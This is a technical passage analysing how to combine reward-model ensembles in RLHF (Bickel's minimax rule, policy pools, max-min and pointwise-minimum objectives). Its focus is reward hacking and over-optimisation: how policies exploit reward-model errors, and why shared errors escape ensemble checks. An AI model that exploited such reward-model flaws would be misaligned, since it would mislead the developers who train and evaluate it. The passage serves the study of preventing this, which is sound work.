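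This cap can matter a great deal with an ensemble. Suppose one of five reward models scores an exploiting response 20 points above the reference response, and the other four score it 2 points below. All five score another response, a good one, 1 point above the reference.

| Method | Exploiting response | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lead, in points | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Bickel's rule, probability | 0.60 | 0.73 |
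| Plain average of probabilities | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The mean of the scores picks the exploit, while both methods that use probabilities pick the good response. The sigmoid causes this difference. The rule's weights weaken the sigmoid's effect here, because the rule counts the four models that rate the exploit low as one, but the weights help in the reverse case. If four models overrate the exploit and only one does not, the plain average rises to 0.82, while the rule's value stays at 0.60. However, if any one model gives a response a probability of 1 of beating the reference, the rule never puts that response below 0.5, whatever the others predict.

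The result also depends on comparing each response with the reference response. If the rule compares the two responses directly, it favours the exploit with 55% probability.

Fu and colleagues' experiments suggest that capping the reward can make a large difference in training. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and had a stronger language model compare its answers with those of the starting policy. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on the raw score won 0.1% of comparisons (adjusted for length), and the one trained on the sigmoid reward won 71%. Training on a reward model made by averaging the weights of several reward models gave a win rate of 61%. Clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its running mean gave 0%, perhaps because those limits rise with the scores.

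Some of this benefit probably comes from steadier training. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make this harder. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. With a single reward model, the sigmoid leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so it cannot affect best-of-n. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a reward between 0 and 1 can multiply the odds of one response over another by at most exp(1/β), which is still a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The cap therefore slows over-optimisation, but if the highest-scoring response is an exploit, a policy with a weak enough penalty will still find it.

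### Combining beliefs about the true reward

A reward model's score can also represent a belief about the true reward, such as a normal distribution centred on the score. This is closest to Bickel's own use of the rule, in which each method supplies a distribution for an unknown quantity. Bickel recommends the action with the lowest expected loss under the combined distribution. That action is the best move in the game if each statistician also aims to keep that expected loss small, as a third aim ranked below the other two.

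Here the action is to choose a policy, and the loss is the true reward with its sign reversed. Since the combined distribution is a mixture, its expected value is the same mixture of the members' expected values:

expected true reward of y = w₁r₁(y) + … + wₖrₖ(y)

The developers should therefore maximise a weighted average of the scores, using the weights set by the minimax step. This objective is not cautious, because a response on which the models disagree sharply gets the same reward as one on which they all agree if the weighted averages are equal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) found the same problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, with robots that are unsure of their reward function. They note that planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the mean reward function, which ignores the uncertainty, so they added an explicit aversion to risk.

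The weights depend on how much uncertainty the developers attach to each score. If they treat every reward model as certain, the distributions don't overlap, the best weights are all 1/k, and the rule is the same as the ensemble mean. If they allow for some error, the rule favours outliers. Take three models that score a response at 0, 1 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distributions around 0 and 1 overlap heavily, while the one around 10 barely overlaps with either. The rule's weights are about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. The combined score is 5.0, compared with a plain mean of 3.7.

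These weights follow from the capacity formula: when groups of distributions don't overlap, each group's total weight is proportional to exp(C), where C is the capacity of that group alone. A single distribution has a capacity of zero and the overlapping pair has only 0.11 nats, so the pair together gets barely more weight than the outlier. This helps if the outlier is the only model that detects a flaw, but if it is the only model whose errors the policy exploits, the rule increases the reward for exploiting them.

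The best policy for a weighted average of reward models is a normalised, weighted geometric average of their separate optimal policies. Each reward model's own optimal policy is πᵢ = π₀ exp(rᵢ/β)/Zᵢ, and raising each πᵢ to the power wᵢ and multiplying the results gives π₀ exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ/β), up to a constant. *MPO* (2025) uses this relation to build a policy for several rewards from policies trained on one reward each. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) treats a reward model as a distribution proportional to exp(r), and so describes the combination as a logarithmic opinion pool. Bickel preferred linear pools, but the best policy under a linear pool of beliefs is a logarithmic pool of the separate policies.

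Averaging can still reduce over-optimisation, for the usual reason that independent errors partly cancel. Wang and colleagues calculate how far this goes in a simple model of yes-or-no questions with normally distributed errors. If the errors of m equally good models have a correlation of η, the ensemble is worth

m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

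The rule's weights take no account of which models are right. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the change in true reward from optimising a proxy r equals a covariance under the reference policy:

change in true reward = Cov(true reward, exp(r/β) / E[exp(r/β)])

The second term is the factor by which optimisation multiplies a response's probability. True reward falls below its starting level when the responses that gain probability tend to be worse than average. Reweighting the ensemble changes those factors, but Bickel's weights depend only on how the members' distributions differ, so they are as likely to lower the covariance as to raise it.

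No other fixed weights would remove the risk entirely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. A weighted average of imperfect reward models is also a proxy, so the result applies to it.

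### Combining policies

The remaining option is to optimise a separate policy for each reward model and apply the rule to the policies. A policy is a probability distribution over responses, so this option fits the rule's mathematics most directly. The result is a linear pool, π⁺ = w₁π₁ + … + wₖπₖ. To sample from it, developers pick one policy at random for each prompt, with the weights as probabilities, and use it to generate the whole response.

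The pool's true reward is the weighted average of its members' true rewards, so it can never exceed the best member's. With two members, each has a weight of at least 37%, so a policy that has over-optimised an exploitable reward model still produces at least that share of the pool's responses.

The toy case from the first section shows how this compares with averaging the scores. A flawed reward model scored two ordinary responses 0.62 and 0.48 and a rare, odd one 0.64, although their true qualities were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. We now add a second reward model, without the flaw, that scores them 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. The table gives the average true quality of each policy. Before optimisation, this average is 0.743.

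| β | Flawed model alone | Second model alone | Linear pool of policies | Policy for the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.885 |
| 0.005 | 0.555 | 0.900 | 0.755 | 0.900 |
| approaching 0 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.650 | 0.900 |

The linear pool over-optimises, although less than the flawed model alone. The policy for the mean score does not over-optimise, and at β = 0.04 it is better than either of the separate policies. This is possible because it is a geometric average of the two, so a response is common under it only if it is common under both. The flawed model's policy gives the odd response 6% of the time, and the other policy almost never does. The policy for the mean score gives it about 0.1% of the time.

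The comparison reverses if the flaw is bad enough. If the flawed model scores the odd response at 1.00 instead of 0.64, that response's mean score becomes 0.65, the highest of the three. As β approaches 0, the policy for the mean score then gives the odd response every time, and its true quality is 0.4, while the linear pool still gives the good response half the time and stays at 0.65. One model's error, however large, can affect only that model's share of the pool, but a large enough error can determine every response the mean-score policy gives. This is an advantage of pooling policies, but it comes from the mixing itself, so equal weights would provide it too.

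Mixing also keeps the pool closer to the reference policy than its members are on average. Putting π₀ in place of Q in the identity behind the redundancy-capacity theorem gives

D(π⁺‖π₀) = Σ wᵢ D(πᵢ‖π₀) − C

The saving is the capacity C, which is at most log k for k policies. With five policies, it is at most 1.6 nats, which is less than the distance best-of-n moves with 16 samples.

### When almost every policy is extreme

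With only two outcomes, the rule can ignore all but two models. This starts to fail once the rule has to handle two preference pairs together. Suppose one reward model gives the two pairs probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, a second gives 0.10 and 0.95, and a third gives 0.60 and 0.60. The third model lies between the others on each pair, but no weighted average of the others gives 0.60 on both, so all three models are extreme. Bickel's formula for several independent events gives each method (here, each reward model) a single weight for all the events, so it has this problem whenever it covers more than one pair.

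For one policy to be a weighted average of the others, the same weights would have to reproduce its probability for every response a language model can write, and the number of possible responses is enormous. Even a reward model that scores each response exactly halfway between two other models usually fails this test. Its optimal policy is the geometric average of theirs, which equals a weighted arithmetic average only if the gap between the two models' scores takes no more than two values across all responses.

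Results on random points suggest how general this is. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. A new point is almost never a weighted average of N earlier ones unless N is larger than about 2^(d/2)/d, which is about ten trillion for 100 dimensions. The paper also reports tests on real images, using 30 dimensions of a trained network's features. For two standard image collections, about 1% of the test images or fewer were weighted averages of the training images. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) gives conditions under which every point in a random set is extreme with a probability close to 1.

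Reward models trained on the same data are not random points, but such strong results aren't necessary for an ensemble. If it has five or ten members and there are at least as many possible responses, all of the policies are extreme unless their probabilities satisfy an exact linear equation.

An extreme distribution can still have zero weight, as the last section showed. But when the policies barely overlap, this cannot happen either, and the weights approach 1/k. To see why, imagine a reader who knows the weights, sees one response and works out how likely each policy is to have written it. Let sᵢ be the average of −log(the probability the reader gives to policy i) when policy i really is the author. The distance from policy i to the pool is then

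D(πᵢ‖π⁺) = −log wᵢ − sᵢ

These distances are all equal at the best weights, so wᵢ is proportional to exp(−sᵢ). If the reader always assigns the true author a probability of at least 99%, every sᵢ is between 0 and about 0.01, so no two weights differ by more than about 1%.

Long responses make this likely. If two policies differ by an average of only 0.05 nats per token (a word or part of a word), they differ by 10 nats over 200 tokens, and one response is usually enough to tell the policies apart. Computing the weights is then no better than setting them equal. *Achieving near-Capacity on Large Discrete Memoryless Channels with Uniform Distributed Selected Input* (2010) uses a similar shortcut for communication channels, getting close to capacity by choosing a subset of the symbols and using them equally often.

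The rule also becomes less resistant to duplicates. Exact copies of a policy still share the weight of one, but ten policies trained from slightly different reward models with the same flaw may be easy to tell apart by their wording. The rule then counts them as ten, and if the ensemble also has one sound member, about 91% of the pool's responses come from flawed policies.

Developers still don't have to set any weights by hand, and the rule still guarantees that no member's KL divergence from the pool exceeds C. Predicting a member's responses with the pool instead of the member itself therefore raises the average log-loss by at most log k. This would be valuable if the aim were to imitate an unknown ideal policy that is certainly in the ensemble. It does not protect against exploited errors, because a low log-loss only requires the pool to give enough probability to whatever each member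 writes. If the weights are equal and one of five policies always gives a response that exploits an error, the pool gives that response at least a fifth of the time.

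## How the rule differs from optimising the worst-case reward

Bickel's rule and worst-case optimisation are both called "minimax", but they limit different losses. Applied to policies, Bickel's rule limits D(πᵢ‖π), which measures how badly the pool π predicts each policy πᵢ. Worst-case optimisation depends instead on the reward that π's own responses earn, so π must avoid responses that some reward model scores badly.

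### Reversing the KL divergence

The smallest change to the rule is to swap the two arguments and minimise the largest D(π‖πᵢ). The divergence is then averaged over the responses that π generates, so it heavily penalises π for producing responses that a member almost never produces, but only lightly for leaving out responses that a member often produces. Bickel used this direction in other work from 2011 to reconcile a single distribution with a plausible set.

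The solution is a logarithmic pool, as Balsubramani (2026), in *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm*, proves for any finite set of distributions without zeros. The proof mirrors the one for Bickel's rule. Let π_w be the geometric average of the policies with weights w, rescaled to sum to one, and let C(w) = −log Σ π₁(y)^w₁ ⋯ πₖ(y)^wₖ, where the sum runs over responses. Then for any policy π,

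Σ wᵢ D(π‖πᵢ) = C(w) + D(π‖π_w)

Suppose an opponent chooses the weights to make the left side as large as possible. For a fixed π, the opponent puts all the weight on the farthest member, so the developers face the original problem. The left side is convex in π and linear in w, so by Sion's minimax theorem the order of the moves does not matter. If the opponent moves first, the developers' best reply is π_w, which reduces the left side to C(w), so the opponent picks the weights with the largest C(w). At those weights, every member with a positive weight is equally far from the pool, and the others are no farther.

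*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows the same contrast between the two pools when developers penalise distance from several reference policies at once. Penalising D(π‖πᵢ) limits the policy to responses that all the reference policies can produce, while penalising D(πᵢ‖π) does not. Policies optimised from the same reference policy can all produce the same responses, so none of them can completely veto a response that another can produce.

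The limit of 63% on any weight does not survive the reversal. Suppose one policy gives a response a probability of one in a million and another gives it one half, with all other responses lumped together as the second outcome:

| Method | Weights | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bickel's rule | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Reversed divergence | 0.21 and 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic pool with equal weights | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.001 |

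If the first probability falls to one in a trillion, its weight under the reversed divergence drops to 0.13, and the weight approaches zero as the probability does. The minimax weights therefore weaken the veto. If the response is an exploit, the reversed rule produces it 50 times as often as a policy trained on the plain mean of the scores, which is the logarithmic pool with equal weights.

The reversed rule can also veto the wrong response, because it favours responses that no policy makes very unlikely, and those can still have low reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one good and one an exploit, which are equally likely under the reference policy, and β is 1. Both reward models score the good response 1, but the first scores the exploit 10 and the second scores it −2. A policy optimised for the first model gives the good response only about once in 8,000 tries, which nearly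 vetoes it. The reversed rule then gives the exploit 75% of the time, compared with 55% under Bickel's rule and 95% under the mean score.

### Max-min optimisation

Max-min optimisation deals with reward directly. It chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward over a set of reward functions is highest. With the usual KL penalty, the developers maximise

minᵢ E[rᵢ(y)] − β D(π‖π₀)

where the expectation runs over responses from π. Again an opponent can choose weights, this time to make Σ wᵢE[rᵢ] as small as possible. For fixed weights, the developers face ordinary reinforcement learning on the averaged score r_w = Σ wᵢrᵢ. The best value they can reach is β log Z_w, where Z_w is the average of exp(r_w/β) under the reference policy. The objective is concave in π and linear in w, so Sion's theorem applies here too. The opponent picks the weights that minimise β log Z_w, and the developers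 answer with π_w, the optimal policy for r_w.

Max-min optimisation therefore trains on a weighted average of the scores, as the ensemble mean does, but with the weights that minimise the highest objective value a policy can achieve. The policy and weights form a saddle point, so changing the policy alone cannot raise the objective and changing the weights alone cannot lower it. The derivative of β log Z_w with respect to wᵢ is the expected score that model i gives to π_w. At the saddle point, all the models with positive weight therefore give the policy the same expected score, and no other model gives it a lower one. Bickel's rule equalises prediction losses in the same way.

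The rule sets its weights from the reward models' scores alone. Wang and colleagues instead fit the weights to a small sample of responses whose true reward is known, and allow negative weights for models whose scores tend to fall as the true reward rises.

Max-min weights aren't limited to 63% either. If a policy optimised for one model alone still gets its lowest expected score from that model, that model gets all the weight. This happens with the second model in the exploit example, and the exploit's share falls to 5%.

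That success depends on both models scoring the good response 1. The max-min weights depend on the free constant in each model's scores. In the first section, one reward model scored responses A and B at 3 and 1, and another scored them at −1 and 0.5. The table shows the effect of adding a constant to both of the second model's scores when the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β is 1.

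| Constant added | Weights | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 71% |
| 4 | 1 and 0 | 88% |

The policy mixture from Bickel's rule gives A 54% of the time in every row, and the mixture from the reversed rule gives it 55% of the time. Both percentages depend only on the optimised policies, which such constants don't change.

The identity from the first section shows exactly where the constant enters. For each reward model,

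E[rᵢ(y)] − β D(π‖π₀) = β log Zᵢ − β D(π‖πᵢ)

The term β log Zᵢ is the best value any policy could reach if model i were the true reward. The last term is the regret, which is the shortfall from that best value. Reversing the divergence therefore minimises the largest regret, while max-min optimisation maximises the lowest value. Adding a constant to a model's scores changes β log Zᵢ but not the regret. Grünwald and Dawid make this distinction for general losses and consider regret the more natural target in many statistical problems.

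Regret has a serious drawback when the aim is to limit over-optimisation. In the exploit example, a policy that always gives the good response has a regret of 9 under the first model, because that model scores the exploit so highly. A policy that always gives the exploit has a regret of only 3 under the second model. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours the exploit, and does so more strongly the more the first model overrates it.

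Developers can keep the max-min objective and fix the constants by subtracting from each model its average score under the reference policy. The reference policy then averages zero under every model, so the max-min policy must average at least as much as the reference policy under each one. If the true reward is one of the models, or a weighted average of them, optimisation cannot lower its average below the reference policy's. None of the other methods discussed so far offers this guarantee. But in the exploit example, no policy beats the reference policy under both models, so max-min optimisation now returns the reference policy, which gives the exploit half the time.

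Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply max-min optimisation to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*, but their aim is fairness between groups of people with different preferences. To find the groups, they assign each annotator to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, retrain each model on its own annotators, and repeat until the groups settle. At each step of policy training, they find the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, and run a PPO update on that group's reward with a KL penalty. They never compute the weights explicitly, but a reward model that often gives the lowest score is used for more of the updates.

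In Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes, then compared a trained 7-billion-parameter model's answers with those of the original model. They repeated this for three pairs of groups. When one group supplied ten times as many annotators as the other, a policy trained on a single reward model won 45–46% of comparisons by the smaller group's standards, while the max-min policy won 56–60%. However, the max-min policy's reward models came from evenly split annotators, so the fairer comparison is with a policy trained on a single reward model from an even split, which won 52–54%. The max-min policy's lead is then 2 to 8 points on 50 test prompts, which are too few to be confident of an improvement.

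A low score also means something different for an ensemble than for groups. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, each reward function is meant to represent what one group of people wants, so a low score identifies a group that the policy serves badly. The members of an ensemble all estimate the same true reward. A low average score from one member may mean that it is penalising an exploit, or only that its scores start from a lower baseline. Chakraborty and colleagues compare average scores across reward models, so their method has the same problem with arbitrary constants.

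### The pointwise minimum

The pointwise minimum replaces the ensemble with a single reward:

r_min(y) = minᵢ rᵢ(y)

Coste and colleagues use the term "worst-case optimization" for scoring each response by the lowest score any reward model gives it. This rule uses only the scores for one response, so developers can apply it in best-of-n or PPO without changing anything else. Max-min optimisation is harder to run because it requires each model's average score over many of the policy's responses.

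It is also more cautious. In max-min optimisation, the opponent commits to one set of weights before seeing any response. Under the pointwise minimum, the opponent sees each response first and then picks the reward model that scores it lowest. Since r_min never exceeds any rᵢ, its expected value cannot exceed any model's expected value:

E[minᵢ rᵢ(y)] ≤ minᵢ E[rᵢ(y)]

*MaxMin-RLHF* is even less cautious because it also averages each model's scores over prompts, so a model's high scores on some prompts can make up for its low scores on others.

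Taking the pointwise minimum is equivalent to max-min optimisation over a much larger set of reward functions, which also explains its extra caution. This set contains every function that gives each response a score from one of the models, and the model can differ from response to response. Two models that disagree on 1,000 responses generate 2^1000 such functions. The true reward may be among them even when it is not a weighted average of the two models. However, the policy must also guard against the others, most of which are implausible because they combine one model's harshest judgements with the other's.

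If every response has at least one ensemble member that does not overrate it, the minimum is a lower bound on the true reward. The policy's average true reward then cannot fall below its average minimum score, but it can still fall far below its starting value. Coste and colleagues' argument for the minimum, that one such member is enough, is therefore not quite right.

For example, suppose response X has a true reward of 5 and the two models score it 0 and 6, while response Y has a true reward of 1 and both models score it 1. Neither response is overrated by both models, but Y has the higher minimum score. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, the average true reward starts at 3. It falls to 2.1 when β is 1 and approaches 1 as β approaches 0, while the average minimum score rises from 0.5 towards 1. This is over-optimisation caused by a model that underrates a good response.

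Treating all these methods as ways of averaging policies makes the link between caution and poor prediction clearer. The rule takes an arithmetic average, and the mean score corresponds to a geometric one. The pointwise minimum corresponds to taking the smallest Zᵢπᵢ(y) for each response y, then rescaling. When the Zᵢ are equal, this means rescaling the smallest probability that any member gives each response.

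Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, study a family of averages that runs from the minimum through the geometric and arithmetic averages to the maximum. They prove that from the geometric average to the arithmetic one, the combined distribution always gives every outcome a log-probability at least as high as the average of the ensemble members' log-probabilities. This can fail anywhere outside that range. On the minimum's side of the range, it fails for outcomes on which the members strongly disagree. That is a defect for prediction, but it suits a cautious policy, which should make disputed responses rare.

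### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C equally often, and β is 1. One reward model scores them 2, 4 and 0, and the other scores them 2, 0 and 4. Their true rewards are 2, 0 and 0, so each model overrates one response by 4. By symmetry, the policy mixture and max-min optimisation both use equal weights. The last column gives the largest D(πᵢ‖π), the loss that Bickel's rule minimises.

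| Policy | Probability of A | Average true reward | Largest prediction loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy mixture (Bickel's rule) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Average score, also max-min | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Pointwise minimum | 0.79 | 1.57 | 1.56 |

The ranking by true reward is the reverse of the ranking by prediction. The mixture predicts best because it produces B and C 44% of the time each, and the separate policies mostly produce those two responses. The average score is 2 for every response, so optimising it leaves the reference policy unchanged. The reversed rule gives the same result here because the two Zᵢ are equal. The pointwise minimum scores A, B and C at 2, 0 and 0, so optimising it concentrates probability on A. The resulting policy also fails the test of Razafindralambo and colleagues because it gives B a probability of 0.107, below the members' geometric average of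 0.117.

The example favours the pointwise minimum because the lowest scores happen to equal the true rewards. If the first model were right instead, all three policies would have an average true reward of exactly 2, the same as the reference policy, so using the minimum would neither help nor hurt.

We can add a fourth response, D, which both models score 4 although its true reward is 0. The reference policy produces all four responses equally often.

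| Policy | Probability of D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Policy mixture (Bickel's rule) | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Average score, also max-min | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Pointwise minimum | 0.85 | 0.23 |

Every method now does worse than no optimisation. The max-min guarantee still holds for the two reward models, whose expected scores both rise from 2.5 to 3.4. The guarantee does not cover the true reward, which is not a weighted average of the two.

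The pointwise minimum still has the highest true reward of the three methods, but it also gives D most often, because it lowers the probability of B and C and so leaves more for A and D. Both models score A at 2 and D at 4, so each method gives D about 7.4 times as often as A. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on how bad D is. If D's true reward were −1, the pointwise minimum would have the lowest average true reward despite being the most cautious method, at −0.62, compared with −0.52 for the average score and −0.34 for the mixture. No way of combining these scores could distinguish D from a good response that both models score 4.

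## Why the set of plausible reward models is not known

The plausible set is the only input to Bickel's rule that could separate D from a good response, because it comes from outside knowledge instead of the scores. Suppose developers knew that at most 10% of annotators would prefer D to some reference response. The rule would then return 10%, however highly the reward models rated D, just as it returns the limit when every p-value is below that limit. This protection depends on how accurate the limit is. Bickel could calculate a limit for genes, but nobody has an equally good way to calculate one for reward models.

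### How Bickel limited the plausible set

In the gene case, each method estimated the probability that a mutation had not changed a gene's activity. Bickel's lower limit on that probability comes from Bayes's theorem, which multiplies the odds before seeing the data by the Bayes factor. Here the Bayes factor is the likelihood of the data if the mutation has no effect on the gene, divided by their likelihood if it has one. The lowest plausible odds of no effect are

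(0.8 / 0.2) × L(0) / max L(θ)

where L(θ) is the likelihood of the gene's test statistic when the effect has size θ. Nobody knows how large the effects are. But an average of L(θ) over possible sizes cannot exceed its maximum, so the ratio is the smallest Bayes factor that the data allow. The 0.8 is an assumption that the mutation leaves at least 80% of genes unaffected.

Suppose the data for one gene are 20 times as likely under the best-fitting effect as under no effect. The lowest odds of no effect are then 4/20, a probability of 17%. A method that reports 10% for this gene is implausible.

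Such limits can be strict. In a separate example about a single test, Bickel uses the lower bound −e·p·log p on the Bayes factor, where p is the p-value. This bound holds under common conditions. If p is 0.01, the Bayes factor is at least 0.125. With the same 80% floor, the probability of no effect is then at least 33%, so the p-value cannot be read as that probability.

The floor of 80% is still a judgement. With a floor of 50%, the limit for the first gene drops from 17% to 5%, and the method that reports 10% becomes plausible again. Outside knowledge can also be wrong. Bickel mentions a consortium of geneticists who guessed that between one in a million and one in 10,000 genetic markers are associated with a disease, and cites preliminary evidence that the true share is higher.

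In the gene results, the limit also excluded the q-value method. Bickel had included this method because its estimates tend to be too low, which might offset the other two methods' tendency to overestimate. The rule then mixed only the two methods that Bickel expected to overestimate, and mixing two overestimates cannot correct them.

A method that broke the limit for a single gene was also excluded for all the others. If a method broke the limit for a random 0.1% of items, it would have a 0.2% chance of passing a check on 6,103 items, the number of genes in Bickel's data. Developers who applied strict limits to thousands of responses might therefore exclude every reward model.

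### Why test accuracy sets no such limit

The closest thing to L(θ) for a reward model is the probability it assigns to human preferences outside its training data. Developers could call a model plausible if this probability, or simply its accuracy on those preferences, is high enough. But Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had almost equal accuracy and still often scored different responses highest.

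Suppose, for example, that a reward model overrates one odd type of response by one point and scores all other responses equally, and that the reference policy produces the odd type once in every 10,000 responses. A test set of 10,000 pairs contains about two pairs with such a response. If the model misranks both, its accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points, far less than the random variation between test sets. But with β at 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of the odd type by 22,000, and the policy then produces it 69% of the time.

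Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected test error guarantees that the optimised policy loses little true reward. But they also prove that for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions under which the policy can lose a lot, and that a KL penalty or similar restraint does not remove the problem. The required error can be too low to reach in practice. To be sure that the error on a one-in-a-million response is below 0.1, the average error has to be below one ten-millionth.

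The choice of test prompts also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by the quality of the language model each one produced. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, correlated negatively with that quality. Accuracy on the prompts used for training was a better predictor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes more generally that a reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that optimisation will lead to, which an accuracy figure does not measure.

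Reward models with perfect test results can still assign very different scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider preference data in which annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 10 to the score of every helpful answer and subtracting 10 from every refusal changes no score difference within a compared pair. The new scores therefore fit the data exactly as well as the old ones, but a policy trained on them will hardly ever refuse. If the signs are reversed, the policy will refuse almost everything. A plausible set based on likelihood would have to include both reward models and all those in between. Monteiro Paes and colleagues expect a similar problem when annotators compare step-by-step answers only with each other, or answers that use a search tool only with each other.

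### A faulty model in the set

One faulty reward model can distort the result if developers include every model, which is the simplest option when they cannot tell which are plausible. Suppose three sound models give probabilities of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65 that annotators prefer response A to response B, and a fourth, with a training fault, gives 0.02. Bickel's rule uses only the lowest and highest values. It gives the faulty model 56% of the weight and returns 0.29, whereas it would return 0.625 without that model.

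The last column of the table shows how far a fourth model could move each result if it could report any value at all.

| Method | With the faulty model | Range a fourth model can force |
|---|---|---|
| Bickel's rule | 0.29 | 0.27 to 0.84 |
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.72 |
| Mean of the scores, as a probability | 0.36 | 0 to 1 |
| Median of the probabilities | 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.635 |

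An extreme enough score can move the mean score by any amount, so Bickel's rule is not the most fragile of these methods. But adding sound models helps the means without changing the rule's result. With one faulty model in the ensemble, the mean probability would favour A once the number of sound models grew from three to four, and the mean score would favour A once it reached eight, whereas Bickel's rule would still give 0.29 with a thousand.

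The median looks like the obvious choice here because we know which model is faulty. If the fourth model were instead the only one that penalised a serious flaw in response A, the four numbers would be the same, but 0.29 would be a better answer than 0.61, and 0.02 would be better still.

This also rules out simply dropping whichever model disagrees most with the rest. Doing so would remove broken models, but it would also remove a model that alone gives a low score to an output the others overrate, and such a model is what makes the pointwise minimum worth using. Bickel did not derive the limit for genes from agreement between the methods, so it avoided this problem. It excluded the q-values because they contradicted the likelihood and the 80% floor, and would have done so even if all three methods had agreed.

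### Errors that all the models share

With the faulty model removed, the remaining three predict 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65. All three are wrong if only 20% of annotators prefer A. Bickel's rule returns 0.625 and guarantees that no model in the set is more than 0.0013 nats away, but the true value is then 0.38 nats away, nearly 300 times as far. The guarantee is tight because the models agree, and it does not cover a true value outside their range. Averages, medians and minimums also stay inside that range.

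Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what follows from errors of this kind. They put the scores on a common scale and write each one as the true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the response. The offset, like the free constant in a reward model's scores, does not affect the choice between responses to one prompt. In the simplest case, the error of model j is c + uⱼ, where c is common to every model and the uⱼ are independent. For k models with equal weights,

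variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

average disagreement = (1 − 1/k) Var(u)

Disagreement here is the variance of the scores around their mean. Adding models shrinks the second term of the first formula but does not change Var(c). Wang and colleagues' formula for the number of independent models an ensemble is equivalent to also applies here.

Since c does not appear in the second formula, disagreement can be a misleading warning sign. Take two ensembles of five models in which every model's error has a variance of 1. In the first, where half of that variance is shared, disagreement is 0.4 and the error of the ensemble mean has a variance of 0.6. In the second, where none is shared, disagreement is 0.8 but the error of the ensemble mean has a variance of only 0.2.

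Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic can recover c from the scores without further assumptions. Let h be any function of the response that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error changes the shared error but leaves every score, and so every statistic computed from the scores, unchanged. For example, if five reward models all give refusals an extra point, either refusals really are a point better or all five models share a bias, and the scores are identical in both cases.

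This applies to every method in the earlier sections. Bickel's rule, max-min optimisation and the pointwise minimum would each produce the same policy whether or not the refusals deserved their extra point. So developers cannot work out the plausible set from the ensemble either. They need evidence from outside it, or they have to make an assumption about the structure of the errors, which they cannot confirm from the scores.

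### How search exploits the shared part

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much damage best-of-n can do. They assume that errors average zero and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. If the ensemble picks the highest-scoring of n responses, its score overstates the true quality on average by at most the prompt's offset plus

√(2v log n)

To derive this, call the errors z₁, …, zₙ and take any positive λ. The exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials exp(λzᵢ), which averages at most n·exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most log n/λ + λv/2. This bound is smallest when λ = √(2 log n / v), where it equals the expression above. The loss of true quality, compared with the best of the n responses, averages at most twice that amount.

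The table gives the limit on overstatement, without the offset, when n is 32 and each model's error has a variance of 1.

| Reward models | Errors independent | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 2.04 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.86 |

If the models in an ensemble share half the variance, even an infinitely large ensemble lowers the limit by only 29%. Searching over more responses raises the limit slowly, by a factor of 1.41 when going from 32 responses to 1,024.

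The same result holds for any fixed weights that sum to one, with v now describing the weighted error. In the simple case above, the weighted error is c plus a weighted average of the uⱼ, so its variance is

Var(c) + Var(u) × (w₁² + … + wₖ²)

Any set of weights leaves the shared error unchanged. The remaining error is smallest when the weights are equal, so Bickel's weights cannot improve on the plain mean in this model. If they put 63% on one of the five models and 37% on another, the limit for half-shared errors would rise from 2.04 to 2.31. The theorem covers the rule only when developers compute one set of weights in advance, as Bickel did for the genes. It does not apply when the rule picks the two extreme models again for each comparison, because the weights then depend on the errors.

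Weights can cancel a shared error if it affects the models unequally. If a flaw adds two points to one model's score and one point to another's, weights of −1 and 2 cancel the error. But Bickel's rule never uses negative weights, and developers would have to know the size of the flaw in each model to choose them.

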